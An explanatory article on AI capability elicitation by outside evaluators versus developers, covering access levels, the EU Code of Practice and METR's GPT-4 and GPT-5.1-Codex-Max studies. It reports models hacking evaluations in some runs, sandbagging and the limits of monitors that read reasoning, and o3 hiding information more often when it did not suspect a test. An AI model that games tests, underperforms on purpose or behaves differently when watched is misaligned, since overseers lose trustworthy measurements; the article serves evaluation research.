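# Do Outside Evaluators Get More out of AI Models than Their Developers Do?

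## What is elicitation, and how would we know that outsiders do it better?

In AI testing, elicitation means raising a trained model's performance so that a test shows the best the model can do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this with their own models. Outside evaluators, which are government institutes and independent organisations, also do it when they test developers' models, mostly to learn how dangerous those models could be. These evaluators usually have less access, time and computing power than the developer.

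We would expect the company that built a model to get the most out of it. It matters whether this is always true, because outside evaluators publish some of their methods. Publication may speed up AI development if the methods are new to developers. Otherwise, it mostly tells the public what the companies already know.

### How a score can rise without a new model

Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights. Its test score also depends on factors such as the wording of the question, the programs it can run, the number of attempts it gets, and the amount of text it may produce. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it describes only a test configuration. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the performance that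 better elicitation could achieve.

Suppose that, in a test, a model has to write a short Python function that takes a list of room bookings, each with a start and end time, and returns the largest number of rooms in use at once. Hidden checks run the function on lists the model never sees. In one list, a booking ends at 10:00 and another starts at 10:00, so one room is enough. A model that answers immediately writes a neat function that returns 2 for this list, and fails the test.

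The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that the model receives. An evaluator can tell the model to reason step by step, or to list awkward inputs before it writes any code, or can put a few solved problems before the question. A list of awkward inputs will quite likely include back-to-back bookings. These methods make the answer longer, which takes more computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that step-by-step reasoning multiplied the computation needed for an answer by up to ten.

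Tools let a model run code, which a better prompt alone can't do. With a Python interpreter, the model can call its own function on two back-to-back bookings, get 2 when the answer should be 1, and correct the code. Other common tools are a command line and a web browser.

The evaluator can also ask for many answers and choose among them. If each attempt at the bookings function has a 20% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Under the "pass@10" scoring rule, the model succeeds if any of ten attempts passes, so its expected score is about 89%. If it may submit only one answer, it needs a way to choose among the ten. A majority vote would work badly here, because most of the attempts share the same mistake. Running the candidates on example cases works better, provided the examples include a back-to-back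 pair. AlphaCode, a coding system that DeepMind presented in 2022, used roughly this method. It generated thousands of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved on further machine-written tests, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups.

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that gives it tools and lets it act in repeated steps. For the bookings task, the scaffold might have the model write some tests and then the function. It would then run the tests on the function and send any error message back to the model with a request for a revision. More elaborate scaffolds keep notes between steps or have a second copy of the model criticise the first one's code.

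Each round of that loop uses tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the token budget caps how many the model can use on one attempt. Suppose the first round of revision fixes a crash on an empty list, the second fixes a mix-up over time formats, and the fourth fixes the back-to-back error. The model then fails if its budget covers only three rounds but succeeds if it covers five, even though the weights, prompt, tools and scaffold are the same.

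Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights through a small amount of further training. The evaluator might train the model on a few thousand solved scheduling problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that such training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run. In one method they review, a model writes its own coding puzzles and tries to solve them, a Python interpreter checks the answers, and the model is trained on the correct ones. Even fine-tuning can fail to bring out the best a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task best by some inhuman strategy, which training on human demonstrations would never bring out.

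### Who the outside evaluators are, and why they want a model's best

Six organisations do much of the outside testing:

- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has studied the capabilities and risks of advanced models since November 2023.
- NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government's testing centre, inside the Department of Commerce. In May 2026, when its name was still CAISI, NIST announced agreements for it to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.
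- METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent organisation known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds a stated share of the time, usually 50%.
- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or pursue goals covertly.
- Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack.
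- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Not all outside evaluators publish their findings. CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. People outside the center therefore cannot assess what it now learns about elicitation.

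Someone assessing a model's danger cares about the most that a determined person could get from it, while a customer cares about its usual performance. METR (2024) gave three reasons for this focus in its guidelines for testing autonomous abilities. First, thieves, the company's own staff or, if the model is open, anyone who downloads it could modify the model. Second, even if nobody can touch the weights, a widely available model will have a great many users trying clever prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict what they will find. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that harder to do.

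METR proposed that evaluators do some basic elicitation, though not all the work a determined user might do, and then sort the failures that remain. A "spurious" failure has an easy general fix, as when a bug cuts off half the instructions, or the model submits its function unchecked with most of its token budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a hard concept. Other failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. A model that checks every line may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry would hurt it elsewhere. Evaluators may repair spurious failures even during the final test, or count those runs as successes, while real failures still count as failures. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation with it. An evaluator who counts spurious failures as successes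 will report a higher score than a developer who does not, even when the model behaves identically.

Government institutes have since included the distinction between best and typical performance in shared guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to learn what a model can do. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about that model's limits.

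### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten percentage points on a coding test is hard to compare with the same gain on a biology quiz. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement as a given elicitation method. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the method, and reaching that score without it would have taken an estimated compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

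With additions to its fine-tuning and answer selection, a version of AlphaCode with 300 million parameters (individual weights) solved 7.5% of the problems in a coding benchmark. A version with a billion parameters and none of the additions solved 6.7%. The larger model had taken about six times as much compute to train, so the additions helped at least as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. Similarly, with a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible solutions, GPT-3.5 did better on short programming problems than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold helped more than a tenfold increase would have. But it also used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

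Most of the methods in the review had a gain above five, and some were above twenty. These estimates date from the era of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and were rough even then. Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other people's papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark, which makes any other method look good by comparison. Where a bare model cannot do the task at all, as with most tasks that need a browser, the ratio is meaningless. The gains of several methods also cannot be multiplied together, since the returns probably diminish. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models themselves, so an evaluator today starts from a baseline that already includes much of what the 2023 methods added.

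The unit also doesn't indicate who found a method. The review's questions for future research included which actors had historically discovered the better enhancements and with what resources.

### AISI's protocol

In July 2025 UK AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist of working rules that its evaluation-science team had put together over two months. Much of it is standard experimental practice. Researchers set a baseline before trying to improve on it, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a pilot, and keep the tasks they tune on separate from the tasks they report. They record which methods worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Other items concern technique, such as finding and fixing glaring failures first, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting method that could plausibly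 help. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in how much of this work they could do themselves.

It is important to keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the reported score. An evaluator who has watched the bookings function fail could add a line to the prompt saying that a booking which ends at 10:00 does not overlap with one that starts at 10:00. This would raise the score without revealing anything about the model. The International Network's 2026 guidance, which draws on AISI's protocol, describes tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for free exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, kept unseen until the end, for the reported score.

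In its protocol, AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks. It treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and has a working group to maintain them. Poor transfer makes any single discovery less valuable, because a scaffold that an outsider has tuned to one model may do little for its successor. Practitioners at companies and institutes alike keep most of their craft knowledge in their heads and private notes, so it is hard to establish afterwards who knew what.

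### Three claims that are easy to run together

A developer's own evaluation only ever gives a lower bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes this argument: the developer measures what its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget brought to the surface, and a third party with a better scaffold, more compute or different hunches can exceed it. The argument is right as far as it goes. An evaluator's score is a lower bound too, however, and the developer may be the one who can exceed it. To show that outsiders actually do better takes evidence about particular cases, and people who cite such cases tend to slide between three claims:

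- **Higher score:** an outside evaluator measured a higher score than the developer had published.
- **New method:** an outside evaluator found a method that the developer did not know.
- **Adoption:** the developer went on to use that method.

Imagine that the bookings function is one of a hundred coding tasks. The developer reports that the model scores 40%. An evaluator reports 60%, using a scaffold that makes the model write its own tests before writing any code.

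To establish that the evaluator scored higher, we need the details of both tests. Both must have used the same version of the model, the same tasks and the same scoring rule. We also need to know the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools, and whether safeguards that make the model refuse were on. The evaluator's 60% should come from tasks it did not tune on and have a margin of error. Someone should also have read the transcripts for cheating, because in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) the agent had hacked the evaluation in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks. If all this checks out, the evaluator did beat the developer's published score. That is a modest claim, because the developer may have published a figure from a standard, low-compute setting to allow a fair comparison with its previous model, and may have had an unpublished score of 65%.

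The new-method claim is about what the developer knew, and a published score is poor evidence of that. Companies have commercial reasons to keep good methods to themselves. A pilot risk assessment in early 2026 gave some idea of how much they hold back. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used them. METR called the access unprecedented, and most outsiders usually have none of it. So if a search of the published literature finds no earlier use of the test-first scaffold, that shows only that nobody had published it. Public material can't fully confirm the claim, because a single dated internal memo describing the method could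 still refute it.

Some evidence would come close to showing that a developer did not know an outsider's method. The developer could say, with details, that the method was new to it. Or the developer could make its best effort and record the score before seeing the outsider's method, and the outsider could then beat that score on fresh tasks. Under a version of this idea in METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators were to declare that they did not expect another team to improve much on their result, and ideally another team would then try. Safety tests before a release are a weaker substitute, since the developer has at least stated that it was trying to get the model's best performance. If an outsider beats that result under matched conditions, the people who ran the developer's test probably lacked the method or the time to apply it. Their colleagues may still have known the method, since a large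 company can have product engineers who use a scaffold every day that its safety testers have never tried.

To show that a developer adopted an outsider's method, we need dated evidence that the outsider published it, or reported it privately to the company, before the developer first used it. We also need something that connects the developer's use to the outsider's work, such as a citation, an acknowledgement from staff, or a detail too particular for coincidence. "Write the tests first" would not qualify, because programmers have given each other that advice for decades and two teams could easily arrive at it separately. The method need not have been new to the developer. A company may have known about an idea but not used it until an outsider's result showed that it was worth the trouble, and that would still be an effect of outside research.

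## What access, time and computing power do outside evaluators get?

Outside evaluators work with whatever access the developer agrees to provide. Some wait until release and pay for the product like any other customer. Others get a version without safeguards a week or two before release, and a few have seen confidential documents. These terms limit how well an outsider can elicit a model's capabilities, so any comparison with the developer's own results has to account for them.

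### What a developer can provide

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside evaluators can be given into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends text to the model and reads what comes back. Black-box access can still include things that customers don't get. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It may let the evaluator switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. It may also show the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

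The chain of thought helps an evaluator interpret a failure. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find a flaw in some network software, and the model reports that there isn't one. The chain of thought might show that the model searched properly and missed the flaw, that it found the flaw and decided not to report it, or that its search tool crashed. Only the first case shows a limit on the model's ability.

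Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and some control over them. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it picks each token, and see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. White-box access lets evaluators see everything the model computes on the way to an answer, including its activations (the intermediate numbers) and its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output. They can do this without a copy of the weights, either through an interface to the developer's servers or by visiting the developer's offices.

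Access to log-probabilities mostly reduces the number of times an evaluator has to query a model. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who samples 100 answers can estimate that rate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and would need 2,100 answers to bring the error down to one point. If the model answers with a single token, the correct answer's log-probability gives the 30% figure after one query. The reduction in queries is smaller for models that reason at length first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning before it.

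The information that a developer can share covers the training data, the set-up in which it deploys the model, its own test results, and its safeguards. The design of the developer's scaffold is probably the most useful item for elicitation. Charnock and colleagues put it in their most generous tier of disclosure, because it is commercially sensitive. They combined all this into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

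| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, helpful-only version, copies from different stages of training, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, available tools, topics covered in training, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Settings used in deployment, detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
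| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator designs | Scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts, detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

In January 2026, AL3 was still hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues didn't know of any outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, or any company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. They thought developers could already offer AL2 without much risk.

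Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Someone with log-probabilities can work out facts about a model's size and architecture, and a dataset that strips out a model's safeguards would help an attacker if it leaked. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This could spread elicitation methods among developers even when the evaluator publishes and invents nothing.

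### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, "appropriate" could mean current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to these three standards, with AL1 as the minimum, but acknowledged that others could read the Code differently.

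The time requirement is more definite, at no less than 20 business days for most of the serious risks and most testing methods. Evaluation teams should also get the system prompt, training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, including those versions' chains of thought.

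The Code also covers elicitation, requiring signatories to try to minimise the risk that a test underestimates the model, including when the model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). A developer that ran its tests with one basic prompt would have trouble meeting this standard. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations and gradients.

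Actual tests have often been much shorter than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers roughly AISI's first year of work, gives an idea of what evaluators can do in a week by describing three planned tiers of testing. Light, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which included elicitation tailored to the model, took another one to two weeks. The most intensive tests, with full teams of experts, could take several weeks.

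Under this plan, a worrying result in one tier triggered the next. That saves effort, but if weak elicitation makes a model do badly on the automated tests, nothing prompts the evaluator to do the deeper work that would reveal the mistake. AISI itself raised this as an open question, and it had low confidence that its light tests captured a model's most advanced abilities. Evaluators have better software now and can probably do more in a week than they could in 2024, but they still need time to diagnose an unfamiliar model's failures.

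Starting 20 business days before release gives an evaluator more time, but the evaluator may test a different version from the one the public gets, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release.

### METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published the terms of the test along with the results. METR wanted to know whether this model, or anything OpenAI was likely to build in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep itself running outside human control. This required an upper bound on the model's ability, so a small underestimate would do no harm as long as METR could rule out a large one.

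METR received an early copy of the model on 4 November. The next day it received access to a version with visible reasoning, but without an assurance that OpenAI would keep no record of what METR sent. A newer copy arrived on 7 November, and on 11 November METR learned that this was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that copy and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The evaluation took two weeks, half the period in the EU Code.

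The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because the interface it used had no setting for requesting several candidate outputs at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. Performance improved only modestly beyond about 5 million tokens. The 385 longer runs that METR checked for cheating would have used about 12 billion tokens in total if each had used its full budget.

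METR's scoring decisions changed the result by more than the difference between the two models. METR found that the model had cheated in 14 of those 385 runs and marked them as failures. If it had counted them as successes, the time horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks it found to be broken or ambiguous gave 3 hours 28 minutes. With both changes, the figure was about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the published one, for the same model with the same elicitation.

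METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. The two sides informally understood that this review was to check for confidential information, and METR reported that it led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

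Two weeks is too short for an evaluator to be sure it hasn't missed an important technique, so METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions on its second day and had answers to the most critical ones five days later. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

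The assurance on elicitation is useful but narrow. It does not cover techniques that help moderately, though several of those together could matter. It also depends on what the people who answered the checklist knew about the rest of the company. The public cannot tell from it whether OpenAI had any elicitation techniques to share.

The assurance does show that METR thought OpenAI was likely to know about better elicitation. OpenAI also gave METR benchmark scores to check its results against. An evaluator that has received a developer's techniques may well match or beat the developer's published score, but this would not show that the evaluator had discovered anything. METR did make one independent check on OpenAI's engineering, by trying the scaffold from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. That scaffold seemed to do worse on METR's tasks than METR's own, although METR could not run the two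 on exactly the same tasks.

METR has since had broader access, in the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

### The case for access to model internals

METR used the visible reasoning mainly to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It examined 81 transcripts, some by hand and some with a monitor built on GPT-5, and found no sign that the model had considered it. METR acknowledged that this was fairly weak evidence. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. A monitor that reads text will also tend to miss sandbagging that the model doesn't mention in writing.

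Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators now need to see a model's activations, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently in one, an ability called evaluation awareness. In Apollo's joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Researchers with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

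Apollo also cited Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic examined the model's activations and found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness.

Apollo therefore asked for access to activations and fine-tuning, for versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and for "steerable" versions, in which the developer suppresses the internal signals associated with being in a test. It also proposed that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

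The parity rule is easier to defend than the wider claim that every evaluation needs internals. If the developer tests a steered model and the outsider tests an unsteered one, their results are not comparable. But the experiments that Apollo cites mostly concern how a model behaves rather than how well it can perform. A model that deceives people less often when a task looks like a test may still perform at its full ability on a programming task. Internals would matter for a capability score if models held back ability in tests, and METR found no sign of this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it would also benefit from its own proposal.

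### Government testing in 2026

Critics' 2024 complaint that AI companies barely used outside evaluators is no longer generally fair. Apollo says it has been working with all the frontier developers on tests before release, and UK AISI and the US centre have both studied successive versions of companies' safeguards. In 2026 the uncertainty has been more about which government sees a model first and what the public hears afterwards.

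The US centre changed its name this year from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to CAISSI. The new name includes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST describes the centre's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It has $10 million a year for this, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Its officials recently began reporting informally to a White House office.

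The centre has stopped publishing its findings but still issues guidance on methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help that people get from an AI system.

In August, the White House completed a separate framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, under an executive order signed on 2 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that companies can choose whether to take part.

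In September the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model and had given early access only to US organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The US dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even a short-lived request can make an evaluator miss its only chance to test a model before release. The evaluator can still test the public version, but by then safeguards may hide some of the model's abilities, and the developer has already decided to release it.

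In the newest arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire private external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. This sets a deadline for a commitment the companies made in a September accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could do a great deal of elicitation or simply check that the company followed its own procedures. Only an auditor that does its own elicitation could find a method that the developer lacks.

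### Which limits lower the score, and which only make it less certain

Safeguards are the clearest example of a limit that lowers scores. If a model refuses a hacking task, the run normally counts as a failure, even if the model could have done the task easily. Lack of time also lowers scores, because an evaluator with less than a week may not discover that a faulty tool is causing many of the failures, much less build a scaffold that suits the model. A token budget that runs out before the model finishes also lowers the score, though METR's results suggest that a budget of 32 million tokens lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score only slightly. Without fine-tuning, an evaluator may miss abilities that further training would bring out. Not knowing the developer's best techniques can also lower the score, and the evaluator can't tell by how much.

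Other limits make a score less precise without changing its expected value. Without log-probabilities, an evaluator has to rely on repeated sampling, and query limits may leave it with too few samples. Better access would not always help much. Much of the uncertainty in METR's time horizon estimate came from its particular set of tasks, and more access to the model would not have reduced that uncertainty.

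Evaluators who don't know what a model was trained on can overestimate its ability. If the model trained on the test questions or on very similar ones, it may recall answers that it could not have worked out. METR expected that models had trained directly on tasks similar to those in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

Hiding a model's chain of thought from an evaluator affects both the score and how much confidence it deserves. The evaluator has less evidence that the model was trying, and loses a good way to find and fix faults in its own set-up. Access to activations would usually affect only confidence in the score. But if the model was sandbagging, its score would be too low, and an evaluator who could detect and suppress the sandbagging might recover the difference.

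Several of these limits lower outsiders' scores, so an outsider that scores below the developer is not necessarily worse at elicitation. It may have had only a few days with a filtered model. Scoring above the developer despite these limits is more impressive, unless the developer supplied the method.

Confidentiality terms can affect which measurements become public. Under terms like METR's, a developer can block publication of conclusions that depend on confidential access. If an evaluator used that access to find a valuable method that the developer lacked, the developer would have a commercial reason to keep it unpublished. Evaluators may therefore have made more such discoveries than they have published.

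## How much do developers gain from training that outsiders cannot do?

Outside evaluators can write prompts, build scaffolds and pay for tokens, but they can rarely do much post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and acts. Developers do this on a large scale, with the full weights and their own computing clusters. If most of the possible improvement comes from post-training, even a clever scaffold can add only a little.

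### METR's comparison with OpenAI's post-training

In March 2024 METR published the first direct comparison, which measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent and how much METR itself could add. METR wanted to know how much more dangerous a model could become after an evaluation if the developer, or someone who had stolen the weights, kept working on it, so that evaluators could allow a suitable safety margin.

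The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. In some, the agent had to build a small web server, repair a faulty one, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. In others, it had to answer difficult science questions with access to the web, or make rough numerical estimates without it. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The agents' scores had levelled off by that point.

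METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- **Basic:** the model wrote its actions in a plain text format and could run only Bash and Python commands.
- **Chat:** the model used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for calling tools.
- **All tools:** METR added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images, and refined the prompts.
- **All tools plus reward model:** the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model picked one. The reward model was a copy of the same model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

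METR measured OpenAI's contribution by testing three versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold: the raw model, the first public release and the June 2023 update. It measured its own contribution by testing the June model with different scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | All tools plus reward model | 38% ± 6 |

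METR put OpenAI's gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for METR's gain runs from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, and the interval for OpenAI's from about 20 to 32. Even the top of METR's range is below the bottom of OpenAI's. (The agents attempted the same tasks, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.)

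METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold does not reliably produce even a small gain.

### Why the 26 points and the 8 points are not comparable

METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model a dramatically better agent once someone has competently fine-tuned it for that purpose. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

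The 5% score for raw GPT-4 is the least reliable number in the experiment. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Such a model may have the knowledge to repair a server but still fail because it writes commands in the wrong format or makes up their output. Better prompts would have raised the starting score and reduced OpenAI's apparent gain. Later work suggests that raw models are more capable than their usual results indicate. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, guided by the probability the raw model assigns to the text. The method uses extra computation but no training. On mathematics problems, raw models using it nearly matched versions trained with reinforcement learning, and they sometimes beat those versions on other kinds of question. These questions were self-contained, so the result may not carry over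 to long agent tasks.

OpenAI also worked on the model first. Turning a raw model into an assistant is a different job from improving a finished assistant, and it includes the easiest gains, such as getting the model to follow the format at all. METR never ran its best scaffold on the raw model, so we don't know how much its methods would have added without OpenAI's training. A fairer comparison would have given both organisations the June 2023 model and equal time to improve it.

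METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which let the model learn by imitating examples but not by reinforcement, and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR also left out some obvious methods, such as using human demonstrations to fine-tune the model that proposed actions. A better-equipped outsider could probably have added more than 8 points.

The choice of tasks could push the result either way. METR picked tasks that it expected to be moderately difficult for its agents, and for some task families it first checked that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task. This tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. But METR did not select tasks for how dangerous they were, and easy gains might remain on dangerous tasks because OpenAI had presumably trained its models more for ordinary office and coding work than for tasks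 like evading a shutdown. Question answering and reasoning also made up about 61% of the total weight, and a scaffold probably helps less with these than with long computer tasks.

The experiment is good evidence that, for a model of GPT-4's generation, the developer's post-training improved performance more than modest outside work on prompts, tools and answer selection. It has little bearing on whether outsiders know methods that developers lack, because METR did not compare its scaffolds with the ones OpenAI used internally.

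### How a scaffold's method becomes a habit of the model

Since GPT-4, developers have added reinforcement learning on whole tasks to post-training, which used to rely mainly on examples to imitate and human preferences between answers. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose a model is learning to write the room-bookings function from earlier. In 10% of its attempts it happens to write its own tests first, and 80% of those attempts succeed, compared with 20% of the others. Its overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. A common algorithm called GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average for its group. If a correct function earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, attempts with tests score, on average, 0.54 above the group average, and attempts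 without tests score 0.06 below it. The update therefore makes test-writing more common, although nobody told the model to write tests. If the model eventually writes tests every time, its success rate rises to 80%.

Before this training, an outside evaluator could have raised the score from 26% to 80% with a scaffold that made the model write tests first, but after the training the same scaffold does not improve the score.

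A prompt can produce the same behaviour, but only while the prompt is there. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers build agents, argues that prompted reasoning is also fragile, because the model copies a pattern from the prompt and often fails on problems unlike the examples. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the weights, but someone has to produce the demonstrations, and writing out every step of a long research task is very expensive. Reinforcement learning needs only the task and a way to score the result, and it can find strategies that aren't in any demonstration.

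Sang and colleagues write the action of an older agent as *a* = *f*(π), where π is the model's own way of choosing what to do and *f* is the outside program that constrains it. They write a newer agent as simply π. They trace this change in planning, tool use and memory, the three main things scaffolds used to supply.

Outsiders gain less from step-by-step prompting when developers have already trained a model to reason. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times under each condition. Telling models without built-in reasoning to think step by step raised their average performance by 4.4% to 13.5% compared with telling them to answer directly. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, and Gemini Flash 2.5 did 3.3% worse. The reasoning models also took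 20–80% longer when told to think step by step.

Something similar has happened with memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so scaffold designers had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the window filled up, a technique called compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model, which METR tested in November 2025, as the company's first to have learned compaction in training. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives scores for three Claude models with the same compaction set-up on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its compaction budget was, Opus 4.5 reached 68%, and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Because the set-up was the same, the improvement came from the models, though they differ in many ways and we can't credit all of it to better summaries.

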